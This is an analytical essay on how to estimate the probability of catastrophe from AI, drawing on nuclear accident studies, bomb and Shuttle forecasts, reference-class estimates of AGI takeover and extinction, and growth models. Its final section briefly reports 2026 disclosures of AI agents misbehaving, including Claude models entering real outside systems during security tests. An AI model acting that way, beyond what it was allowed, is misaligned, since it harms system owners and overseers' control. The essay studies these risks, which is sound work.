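Raju disputes the much smaller figures that manufacturers and operators have given for newer designs. If reactors in general melted once in 10 million years, the chance of eight melts by 2012 would be negligible. A defender could object that nobody claimed such a rate for the old plants that melted, but Raju argues that the conclusion holds even if safety standards have improved exponentially. Raju's argument about Fukushima is more persuasive. The 2011 tsunami disabled 12 of the site's 13 backup diesel generators at once. If each generator had a one in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that exactly 12 would fail that year would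 be about one in 100 billion.

WASH-1400 also has defenders. A report for EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, calculated that the study understated the risk by a factor of four at most, and most likely overstated it by a factor of 12. But the report also found the study's error bars 13 times too small. *WASH-1400* (1981), in the journal *Nuclear Technology*, compared the predictions with the record of commercial reactors worldwide and of the US Navy's reactors, and reached the same upper limit of four. A factor of four would mean one core melt in 5,000 reactor-years. Since then, the American rate has been roughly at that limit and the worldwide rate well above it, so these defences have held up less well than the study.

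Robert Budnitz, who had served on the Lewis review, offered a better defence in 2015. Bartel quotes him as saying that the study had missed no important accident sequence and that its frequencies were "more or less right". When the NRC repeated the exercise in 1990 with 15 more years of data, it got similar results, though they made the plants look somewhat safer. But the later assessment used the same kind of trees, so their agreement doesn't test the method. The NRC also reported in 1990 that experience had revealed new ways to recover from an accident, as well as failures the first study had recognised less well, including leaking pump seals and hidden dependencies between systems.

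The size of accidents may have been harder to predict than their number. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, compared the curves from such assessments with a list of 99 nuclear incidents since 1952 that had killed someone or cost more than $50,000. Losses followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.7, so incidents costing ten times as much were only about five times rarer. The calculated curves fell much faster as losses grew, and incidents costing over $1 billion were about a hundred times more frequent than predicted. Part of that gap may come from counting different things. WASH-1400's property figures left out damage to the plant and the cost of replacing its electricity, whereas the list includes property damage and lost production. Sornette and colleagues suspect a deeper cause, that damage can multiply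 each time an accident breaks through another safety barrier.

After Chernobyl, the rate of nuclear incidents fell by roughly 70 per cent, but the share that became very costly didn't noticeably change. Operators had become better at preventing incidents but not at stopping them from escalating. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that almost all studies comparing nuclear risk assessments with experience find that the assessments underestimate the risk. But these studies draw largely on the same few accidents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

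### Two calculations about bombs

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to make nitrogen in the air fuse, setting off a reaction that would burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon concluded that it would not. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a 1946 Los Alamos report. They made assumptions that favoured ignition and still found that the burning gas would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it, so the reaction would die out. They gave no probability, but they admitted that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and recommended more work.

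Hundreds of nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, some of them thousands of times as powerful as the first, have not ignited it. On its own, this record is limited evidence that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, since nobody would be alive to record the opposite result. The better reason to trust that conclusion is that physicists now understand the reactions well and still find that they would lose energy too fast to spread.

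The same laboratory got a different calculation badly wrong. Castle Bravo was a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15 (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008, *Probing the Improbable*). Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died. The designers had expected the lithium-6 in the fuel to contribute to the explosion but had neglected another form of lithium, lithium-7, which supplied much of the energy.

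The designers of Castle Bravo had ample skill, money and reason to be careful, and they understood the underlying physics, but their model left out a reaction. The argument about the atmosphere could have contained a similar omission, but it was more robust because it had to show only that losses would exceed gains, and it used assumptions deliberately chosen to favor the opposite result. A prediction of yield has no such margin, so anything the designers left out would directly affect the predicted yield.

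### Gene splicing and the Shuttle

The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 had no failure rates to work from and did not estimate a probability of harm. They ranked gene-splicing experiments by how dangerous they might be and matched each rank with precautions, including sealed laboratories and strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The American government issued similar rules in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years. Laboratories worldwide now splice genes routinely, and nobody has traced an epidemic to the practice.

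The fears were therefore larger than the harm that followed. The precautions may have prevented harm in the first years, but no epidemic followed when governments relaxed the rules, and biologists learned that genes move between species in nature more often than they had thought. It would be unfair to score Asilomar as a failed forecast, since the participants were deciding what to do before they knew the risk. Their precautions were also easy to reverse, so the mistake delayed their work but did little other harm.

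After the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. He found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer one in 100. He noted that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one. Bartel reports that NASA had tried fault trees in the 1960s but backed away from them because the answers were so uncertain.

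NASA lost two Shuttles, *Challenger* and *Columbia*, in 135 flights, or about one in 68. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if the managers' estimate had been right, and 39 per cent if the engineers' had been. NASA's later assessments put the risk at about one in ten per flight up to *Challenger* and one in 90 by the end of the programme. The one-in-ten figure may be too high, because it implies only an 8 per cent chance of the 24 safe flights that preceded the *Challenger* accident. Those flights had helped to persuade managers that the Shuttle was safe, but 24 safe flights in a row would have been unsurprising even at a risk of one in 25.

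*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the engineers who warned against launching *Challenger* with people who warn about AI, and observes that the engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. That is true of the rubber seals they were worried about, which nobody had flown in such cold weather, but less true of the Shuttle as a whole. Feynman's report cites a safety officer who had studied almost 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed, or about one in 24. Allowing for the extra care NASA took with a crew on board, the officer put the Shuttle's risk of failure at about one in 100. The Shuttle was new, but it had a usable reference class, and the managers' estimate of the risk was too low by a factor of a thousand compared with the one based on that class.

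### When the argument itself may be wrong

Castle Bravo is one of the examples that Ord and colleagues use to make a general point about very small probabilities. An expert who calculates the chance of a catastrophe has really calculated the chance given that the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

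Suppose a report gives a risk of one in a billion, there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is seriously flawed, and the risk would be 1 per cent if it were. The case where the argument is sound contributes about one in a billion to the overall risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. The overall risk is therefore about ten thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. In their own example, Ord and colleagues assume a risk of only one in a thousand if the argument is flawed, and get an overall risk of one in a million.

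It is not pessimistic to assume a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They sort the mistakes into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory in the nineteenth century when he put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because no one yet knew of radioactivity. Neglecting the lithium was an error in the model. NASA lost a probe at Mars in 1999 through an error of calculation, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

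Ord and colleagues use the particle collider as their test case. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State in 2000, physicists examined whether it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the planet into more of itself. One influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. It estimated how many strangelets cosmic rays would make by colliding with one another in space. It then argued that newly forming stars would absorb these strangelets, and used the rate at which stars explode to set a limit on the danger. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent, over a million times the reported risk.

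After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the safety argument had overlooked a selection effect. Observers will always find that their own planet has survived, even in a universe where most planets don't. Correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the original limit. The episode supports the claim that safety arguments contain unnoticed flaws. It also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so the probability of disaster given a flaw may be very small.

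That probability is the hardest part of the formula to estimate, and the answer is proportional to it. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues work backwards from an acceptable loss. If society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives for the knowledge gained, and 6.5 billion people are at risk, the chance of destroying the Earth must be below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they thought nobody had justified a figure that low. The collider has since run without catastrophe, but anyone who accepted their numbers would have expected that too, so it doesn't settle whether they were right to ask for more analysis.

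*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research (2017)* reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the analysis of black holes at the collider, cited probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. No human argument deserves that much confidence. His published analysis is more convincing than that figure because it gives three separate reasons for safety. Black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should carry an electric charge, and the Earth would already have trapped charged ones produced by cosmic rays. If they were stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or they would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that still exist. Each later reason guards against a flaw in the one before, which is how Ord and colleagues recommend reducing the risk that remains if an argument is wrong.

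Ord and colleagues argue that the formula gives no reason to avoid trivial acts such as dropping a pencil. Nobody can be certain that dropping it won't end the world, but a disaster is just as likely to follow from not dropping it, so the two possibilities cancel. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if their correction has a 90 per cent chance of being mistaken, a reported risk of one in a billion should still rise to about one in 10 million.

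Allowing for the chance that an argument is flawed changes some of these estimates much more than others. If General Electric's argument had a one in 10 chance of being flawed, and the failure rate was one in 1,000 if it was, the company's estimate of one in 400 trillion becomes one in 10,000, which is within the range that other experts gave at the time. The same one in 10 chance of a serious flaw changes WASH-1400's estimate much less. If the true rate with such a flaw was one in 2,000, one in 20,000 becomes about one in 10,500. Most published estimates of the risk from AI are larger still, so doubts about the argument could move them in either direction. For example, someone whose argument puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 per cent should lower that estimate.

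### Which way the errors went

| Case | What assessors expected | What happened | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor meltdowns (WASH-1400) | 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year | About 1 in 4,000 in America, 1 in 1,900 worldwide | Too low, by perhaps 5 to 10 times |
| Igniting the atmosphere | It would not happen | It did not happen | None |
| Castle Bravo | 4 to 8 megatons | 15 megatons | Too low, by 2 to 4 times |
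| Gene splicing | Possible epidemics; no probability given | No known epidemic | Too high |
| Shuttle, managers | 1 in 100,000 per flight | 2 losses in 135 flights | Too low, by about 1,500 times |
| Shuttle, engineers | About 1 in 100 per flight | 2 losses in 135 flights | Slightly low |

These five cases are not a representative sample. People remember Castle Bravo and *Challenger* because they went wrong, while calculations that correctly predicted an uneventful test seldom get into history books. And if the argument that the atmosphere would not ignite had been wrong, nobody would have survived to include it in the table. The cases therefore don't show that experts underestimate new risks three times out of five, or justify raising any estimate for AI by the average error.

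The better estimates drew on failures that had already happened, whether of pumps and valves or of earlier rockets, and were wrong by a factor of ten or less. The managers' figure for the Shuttle, which was wrong by a factor of more than a thousand, and the early one-in-a-million figure for reactors had little to do with counted failures. Both came from organisations that wanted to go ahead, but that doesn't fully explain the errors, because Rasmussen's team worked for such an organisation too and still raised the reactor figure. Anyone who adapts these methods to AI has to find a comparable source of failure data before claiming similar accuracy.

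## What numbers does the history of technology give?

Engineers could estimate the risk of a meltdown from past failures of pumps and valves, but there is no such record for human extinction. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), still tried to calculate base rates for a catastrophe caused by superhuman AGI. He collected sets of events that the arrival of superhuman AGI might belong to, and estimated how often the events in each set lead to extinction or something comparable.

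He concluded that the chance of AGI causing human extinction by 2070 could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with an average between 0.03 and 4 per cent. He calls the exercise rough and wants readers to adjust the figures. The date is one thing to adjust, because the averages come from estimates for the first fifty years after superhuman AGI exists. They would be the risk by 2070 only if it had existed since 2020. They make more sense as risks conditional on AGI arriving, so a forecaster would still have to multiply them by the chance that it does.

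| Reference class | What the estimates are based on | Range over fifty years | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Other species that died out after one appeared | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Known extinction threats | Asteroids, biological attacks, nuclear war and others | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Threatening inventions | Inventions that might have seemed able to end humanity | 0.6 to 6.3% | 3.9% |
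| Product defects | Recalled cars and meat, withdrawn drugs | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems to date | Reported incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |

He also examined governments and companies, but only to estimate how much of the world's resources a superhuman system might control.

Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to newly capable species, then to known extinction threats, and far less to the rest. These weights reflect his own judgement of which comparisons are informative, and he invites readers to try other weights.

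The method of averaging matters even more. His arithmetic mean across the classes is 3.75 per cent and his geometric mean is 0.03 per cent, more than a hundred times lower. Similarly, the arithmetic mean of 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 is about 5 per cent, but their geometric mean, which gives equal weight to equal ratios, is about 0.3 per cent. The arithmetic mean suits someone who thinks one of the two estimates is right but can't tell which, because a 50 per cent chance of facing a 10 per cent risk is a 5 per cent risk. If they instead regard both estimates as noisy measurements of the same quantity, the geometric mean is more suitable.

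### Ten inventions or ninety-one

AGI fits most obviously into the class of threatening inventions. Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of historic inventions, picked out those he could imagine causing something like extinction, and grouped them into ten categories. None of them caused an extinction, so the observed frequency is 0 out of 10, but this doesn't prove that the next threatening invention will be safe.

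To get an estimate above zero, he started from a prior, a spread of probabilities that someone might hold before looking at any cases. He chose the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice when a chance is unknown. In effect, it treats the observer as having already seen half an extinction and half a survival. After n inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance for the next one is

0.5/(n + 1) = 1/(2n + 2)

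For ten categories, the estimate is 1/22, or 4.5 per cent. When Freitas-Groff counted individual inventions instead, he got 0.5 per cent, which corresponds to 91 inventions (1/184). His third count used the share of today's emerging technologies that people plausibly say could cause extinction. Applying that share to past inventions gives about seven and a half threatening ones and an estimate of 5.9 per cent.

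All three calculations use the same history, in which humanity survived every invention. The gap between 4.5 and 0.5 per cent comes entirely from deciding what counts as one invention. The formula treats each case as a separate test, but gunpowder, dynamite and TNT are not really three separate tests of whether chemical explosives can end humanity. The smaller count is therefore probably closer to the truth. It could be smaller still if it included only inventions that people at the time feared might kill everyone, as some did with the atomic bomb and the particle collider. With three such cases, the estimate would be 1/8, or 12.5 per cent.

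These estimates cover the first ten years after an invention. The fifty-year figures are slightly higher, at 5.0 and 0.6 per cent, and correspond to 9 categories and 81 inventions. They presumably exclude the newest inventions because those have not yet existed that long.

Freitas-Groff also calculated how dangerous such inventions could have been before humanity's survival would look like a fluke. If each had an independent chance p of causing extinction, the chance of surviving n of them would be (1 − p) to the power n. Setting this equal to 1 per cent gives

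p = 1 − 0.01^(1/n)

For n = 10, 0.01 to the power 0.1 is 0.631, so the upper bound on p is 37 per cent. For n = 91, it is 4.9 per cent. Ten safe categories are good evidence against a risk above 37 per cent per category, but weak evidence on whether the risk is 5 per cent or one in a million. Lowering the bound below 1 per cent would take about 460 safe inventions.

The choice of prior affects the estimate as much as the count does. The uniform prior behind Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 1/(n + 2) after n safe inventions, which nearly doubles both of Freitas-Groff's figures. Strangely, both priors also give the first threatening invention a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone. Freitas-Groff acknowledges this and expects his figures for the class to be too high. If we replace the initial 1/2 with a smaller probability, 1/N, as Davidson did for AI's arrival, the estimate becomes 1/(N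 + n).

| Prior | Before any cases | After 10 safe cases | After 91 safe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 8.3% | 1.1% |
| Jeffreys | 50% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Starting at 1 in 100 | 1% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Starting at 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.099% | 0.092% |

Ten safe inventions are strong evidence that a starting estimate of a 50 per cent chance of extinction per invention was too high. An estimate that starts at 1 in 1,000 barely changes, whether there were ten safe inventions or ninety-one. In either case, history gives little help in deciding whether the next invention has a 5 per cent or a 0.1 per cent chance of causing extinction.

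### Nobody records their own extinction

Even ten safe cases may be weaker evidence than the formulas assume, because anyone alive to compile a list of threatening inventions will find that none of them killed everybody.

Suppose the risk of human extinction from each of the ten categories was either 1 per cent or 30 per cent. Humanity's chance of surviving all ten would have been 90 per cent in the first case and 3 per cent in the second, so our survival seems to favour the lower risk by about 32 to 1. But given that someone is alive to look at the record, the chance of finding no extinctions in it is 100 per cent in both cases. If this is the right comparison, the record is not evidence for either risk, and we should keep our prior.

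That conclusion is probably too strong. Imagine someone forced to play Russian roulette with a six-chambered revolver that is either empty or holds one bullet. After ten rounds, with a spin before each, the player is still alive. If the gun held a bullet, the chance of surviving this long would be only 16 per cent, so the player has good reason to suspect that it is empty, even though they could not have observed their own death. Just as the player was alive before the game, humanity existed before it began to make dangerous inventions, so its survival should be some evidence that the risk was low, but the strength of that evidence is disputed.

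Freitas-Groff raises this problem mainly for natural hazards. A long history of survival may make asteroids and supernovas look rarer than they are, through the same selection effect that the early collider analysis overlooked. He thinks that threats such as nuclear war and synthetic biology are too recent for the effect to be large. But this depends on the size of the recent risks, which is what he is trying to estimate, because even a few decades of survival could be misleading if those risks have been large.

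### Mammoths, asteroids and recalled cars

An advantage of Freitas-Groff's favourite class is that people can observe the extinction of other species. The comparison is also common in arguments about AI. Nick Bostrom, for example, has pointed out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas.

After humans spread around the world, 67 per cent of the genera of very large animals died out, along with half of the species. The 67 per cent is Freitas-Groff's highest figure. Other apes are also intelligent, but none is known to have caused an extinction. Averaging over the four living genera of great apes lowers the figure to 17 per cent, about the top of his overall range, and averaging over all 72 genera of primates lowers it to 0.9 per cent. He also included mammals that people have introduced to islands, where each new predator raised a given bird species' chance of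 extinction by about 0.6 percentage points.

The result therefore depends on whether AGI would be more like the first humans or just another clever primate. Using humans as the example is also biased, because the only species able to do this research is the one that took over. Averaging over the other apes partly corrects for that, though it may correct too much if the danger comes from a level of intelligence that chimpanzees never reached.

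The suddenness of humans' arrival may have contributed to these extinctions. Between 62 and 80 per cent of the large animals died out in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, compared with 11 to 26 per cent in Africa and Eurasia, where humans had been present much longer. Freitas-Groff sees a parallel with worries about a sudden jump in AI capabilities. The parallel holds only if gradual exposure would help people adapt to AI as it may have helped elephants adapt to hunters.

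These extinctions took thousands of years, so Freitas-Groff had to convert them into a risk over fifty years. He gave half the weight to the assumption that AGI would cause extinctions no faster than a biological species does, which makes the fifty-year risk from the human cases roughly zero. He gave the other half to the assumption that AGI's speed would depend on how much computation it performs, in which case fifty years would be enough for the full effect. The 6.7 per cent average therefore includes a guess about AI that fossil evidence can't confirm.

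Known extinction threats give a much lower average, about 1 in 19,000 over fifty years. The argument for using them is that killing every human is very hard, whatever the cause, so other threats may show roughly how hard it is. The highest figure in this class comes from extending the trend in biological attacks to 8 billion deaths, the kind of extrapolation that titotal warned against. Freitas-Groff expects the class as a whole to understate the risk from AGI because, unlike an asteroid, a system pursuing a goal might look for survivors.

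Estimates based on product defects vary enormously when the outcome is badly defined. About 58.5 per cent of car models are recalled within fifty years of production, while Freitas-Groff puts the chance that someone dies from defective meat at about 2 in 10 billion. These figures differ by a factor of nearly three billion because they measure different outcomes, and neither measures the chance of a defect that could kill everyone. He considers product defects one of the least informative classes. He trusts the data on AI incidents even less for estimating extinction risk, since none of the curves he fitted to them passed a statistical test.

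Freitas-Groff was surprised to get much higher figures for control than for extinction. He estimates that AGI would control between 5 and 60 per cent of the resources now available to people, with an average of 16 to 26 per cent. He bases this partly on organisations, which he treats as a kind of superhuman intelligence because they combine many minds. American government spending, for example, equals about 44 per cent of the country's economic output. But a government consists of people, many of whom can vote, so its share of the economy is poor evidence of what would happen if people lost control. Much of the economy could also run on AI that still did what its owners wanted.

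### One event, many classes

These classes give different estimates, an example of what philosophers call the reference class problem. A fifty-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons has a different estimated chance of living to eighty depending on whether we treat her as a woman, a smoker or a runner. We can narrow the class by adding more facts about her, but a class of people exactly like her would contain only her, so it would have no past lifespans from which to estimate hers.

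Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects most useful accounts of probability, including many that don't define it as a frequency. He thinks part of the difficulty disappears once we accept that probabilities are always conditional on something. We can then say without contradiction that extinction has a 4.5 per cent chance given that AGI is a threatening invention, and a 0.005 per cent chance given that it is one more alleged extinction threat. But AGI is both, so anyone who has to act still needs to know which figure to use.

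Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, argue that statistical tools can greatly reduce the reference class problem for predictions about many individuals at once, but can't solve it for a single individual's probability. A hospital can check its predictions against thousands of patients and revise the reference classes that work badly. Forecasters can't do the same for the arrival of AGI, because it would be a single case.

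### The case for the outside view

Psychologists have good evidence that people rely too little on reference classes. In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman led a team in Israel that was writing a school textbook on decision making. As he recounts in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he asked everyone to write down how long the team would take to finish a draft, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. The expert, whose own estimate was in the same range, realised that about 40 per cent of those teams had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team finished the book after eight years.

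Kahneman calls the accuracy of that forecast a fluke and bases his case on a general argument. He and Dan Lovallo argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique, neglect the statistics of the past, and become too optimistic because they base their predictions on their own plans. This warning fairly applies to an AI company that believes its safety plan will work because it can't see what would go wrong. The company could check how often other ambitious engineering plans have worked on schedule.

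But Kahneman also says that the reference class must be "properly chosen". The expert in his story knew of several teams that had attempted the same task and could compare them at the same stage. Nobody has a comparable set of past attempts for AGI, so people who take the outside view have to choose a less similar class, and they choose very different ones.

### What past growth predicts

The economist Robin Hanson bases his outside view on the history of economic growth. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he divides human history into three eras. The population of hunter-gatherers doubled about every quarter of a million years. Farming communities doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years, 60 times as fast as farming communities did. Hanson suggests that another transition to faster growth may come,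 probably through machines that can replace human labour.

If growth sped up by the same factors again, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson's article gives a week to a month, somewhat faster than its own factors imply. His estimate of when this might happen is less precise. The economy doubled nine times in the hunting era and seven times in the farming era, and had already doubled ten times in the industrial era, so the next transition could be overdue. But if the right comparison is the growth of animal brains, which doubled 16 times before humans appeared, he would expect the transition around 2075. In an earlier paper, *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998), Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a faster era within a century. That caution is justified, because the pattern is based on only two transitions.

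Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, takes the same history and finds continuous acceleration instead of separate eras. His model is based on the equation

growth rate = s × y^B

where y is the size of the world economy and s is a constant. When B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster, for example because it contains more people who can have useful ideas. Roodman estimates B at 0.55 from data going back to 10,000 BC. Each doubling of the economy then raises its growth rate by about 46 per cent, so the next doubling takes only about two thirds as long. The doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. Roodman's full model, which adds random shocks, gives 2047 as the median year in which output becomes infinite.

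Roodman points out that output can't become infinite. The model also gives a chance of only about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that such an explosion never happens, which would be meaningful only if the model were certainly right. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and could accelerate sharply or collapse. Earlier forecasts of this type give reason for caution. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar equation to 2,000 years of population data and calculated that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. By the time Roodman wrote, population growth had slowed to about 1 per cent a year.

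A third analysis of growth, *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026), instead found that productivity tends to rise by a steady amount rather than a steady percentage. Productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. If it starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it reaches 300 after a century, whereas 2 per cent annual growth would take it to about 720. Extending this pattern of steady gains gives slowly declining growth rates and no explosion.

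The choice between these analyses depends largely on how far back the relevant history goes. None of them measures danger. An economy that doubles every month might be hard to control, but Hanson thinks robots that are well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate people.

### "Reference class tennis"

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to this use of history in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). He was replying partly to a blogger who classed the idea of an intelligence explosion with beliefs that a new world is coming, which supposedly have a success rate of zero. Hanson classed it with farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose, he would compare self-improving AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, after which very little went on as before. He called this exchange "reference class tennis" because each side can answer one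 class with another and no rule settles which to use.

Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view works well for students' homework. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which is also when they said they usually finished. He compared this to drawing another ball from the same barrel. The new essay resembles past essays as closely as they resemble one another, so a forecaster can reasonably rely on past cases alone. He thought farming, industry and self-improving AI differ too much from one another for this approach, so it is wrong to dismiss further arguments about how AI works as excuses.

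Hanson replied in the comments that he had spent far more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments and that his responses had gone well beyond projecting growth rates. He thought it unfair to say he had ended the conversation. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson didn't usually do so, but maintained that one of his posts had. Hanson also argued that inside and outside views lie on a continuum. Outside views use easily observed features, such as growth rates, while inside views depend on longer chains of reasoning about concepts such as "intelligence", whose reliability is harder to check. This is a good reason to be suspicious of an elaborate theory of AI, but it doesn't show which observable features matter.

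Hanson has also used more than one reference class. AI Impacts reports that he thought AI was probably at least a century away, partly because the boom at the time looked like earlier AI booms. Someone who used only those earlier booms as a reference class would have expected the new one to fade, and would have been badly surprised by the systems that followed.

*The Outside View isn’t magic* proposes finding a model with enough variables and data that nobody needs a reference class. Such a model would be ideal, but people use reference classes for AI because they don't have one. The essay acknowledges that some trends, such as Moore's law, the long improvement in computer chips, are strong even though nobody has a convincing explanation for them.

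Threatening inventions clearly fail Yudkowsky's test. Gunpowder and gene splicing have little in common except that somebody could imagine them ending in disaster, so the 4.5 per cent is closer to an analogy than to the forecast for Kahneman's textbook. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and reject every reference class that forecasters have proposed for extinction by AI. Freitas-Groff's range is also too wide to settle existing disputes, since the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent and the AI experts' 3 per cent both fall well inside it.

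Freitas-Groff replies that reference classes should start a conversation, and that people playing reference class tennis can still learn from the estimates each class gives. Some classes are more plausible than others, and comparing them shows which one someone has to accept to defend a high or low estimate. Only the fate of large animals after humans arrived gives a chance of extinction well above one in two. Anyone who relies on history for an estimate that high has to explain why AGI would resemble the first humans and not the other apes. Someone who prefers 1 in 20,000 has to explain why a system that can plan would be no more dangerous than the threats already on the list. Both would then be arguing about how AI behaves, which researchers can at least investigate.

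## Can incidents with today's AI supply the missing experience?

No invention has wiped out humanity, so counting past inventions reveals little about how likely the next one is to do so. Safety engineers face a milder version of this problem where disasters are rare, so they study precursors, lesser events that complete part of the path to a serious accident. When two airliners nearly collide, for example, investigators learn which safeguards failed and how many were left. In 2026, AI developers and testers published many accounts of misbehaviour by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, and these accounts are the nearest thing AI has to an operating record.

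### How reactor engineers score a near miss

The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, pioneered this approach. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, traces the agency's programme to the reviewers of the WASH-1400 study, who urged the NRC in 1978 to analyse precursors with the study's methods. The programme began in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident.

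Analysts start with a real event and find its place on an event tree. They treat whatever failed as having failed, then calculate the chance that every remaining safeguard would have failed too. Suppose, with invented figures, that a storm cuts off a plant's outside power and one of its two emergency generators doesn't start. The other one works, so the core is safe. If the second generator fails one time in 50, and the staff then fail to restore power in time in one case out of 20, the event had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in core damage. That is its score. To estimate the risk for all reactors, analysts add up the scores and divide by the operating time:

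core damage rate ≈ sum of the scores / reactor-years

Ten such events in 1,000 reactor-years would give a rate of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, even though every core survived.

For the programme's first report, analysts reviewed about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. They estimated 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, or about one in 435 reactor-years, which is about 46 times WASH-1400's central figure. Three Mile Island probably accounts for most of that estimate. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, note that the NRC gave the accident a score of 1, and one such score spread over roughly 400 reactor-years already comes to 2.5 per 1,000. They think the score should be lower, because the valve that stuck open could have closed.

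A few serious events still account for most of the combined risk. Hunter's (2025) *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* lists 74 precursors at American plants from 2015 to 2024, two of which carried about 65 per cent of the combined risk. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* counts 63,005 events and conditions that analysts evaluated between 1969 and 2005, of which only three scored above one in ten. The method therefore uses far more data than a count of meltdowns, but less than the number of reports suggests.

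Precursors also show engineers what they had failed to imagine. *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) reports that about 30 per cent of the significant American precursors between 2000 and 2010 were missing from the NRC's risk models. But a record of ordinary faults can miss a rare shock that disables everything at once. On Wheatley and colleagues' rough scoring, events in Japan, South Korea and India unrelated to the 2011 tsunami imply about 1.4 cases of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. That rate implies 0.4 cases over the 2,800 reactor-years those countries had accumulated, whereas the tsunami caused three.

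### Why small asteroids are a guide to large ones

Astronomers can extrapolate from the thousands of small asteroid impacts they have observed to the rare large ones without an event tree. This extrapolation, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, works because a large asteroid obeys the same physics as a small one and does damage in the same way, by releasing energy. Astronomers can also count large asteroids through telescopes, which gives them a separate check on the extrapolation.

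A reactor meltdown differs in kind from a failed generator, and engineers can relate the two only because they know which safeguards stand between them and roughly how often each one fails. With AI, there is no physical law relating small failures to large ones, and no agreed list of the safeguards in between. People can still extend a curve fitted to past incidents, as Freitas-Groff did with older AI incidents, but they have no independent reason to think the curve continues.

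### The record in late 2026

In *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (September 2026), OpenAI committed to publishing cases in which its models behave in ways it didn't intend. It published the first six reports at the same time and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A month later the total had reached 19 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests.

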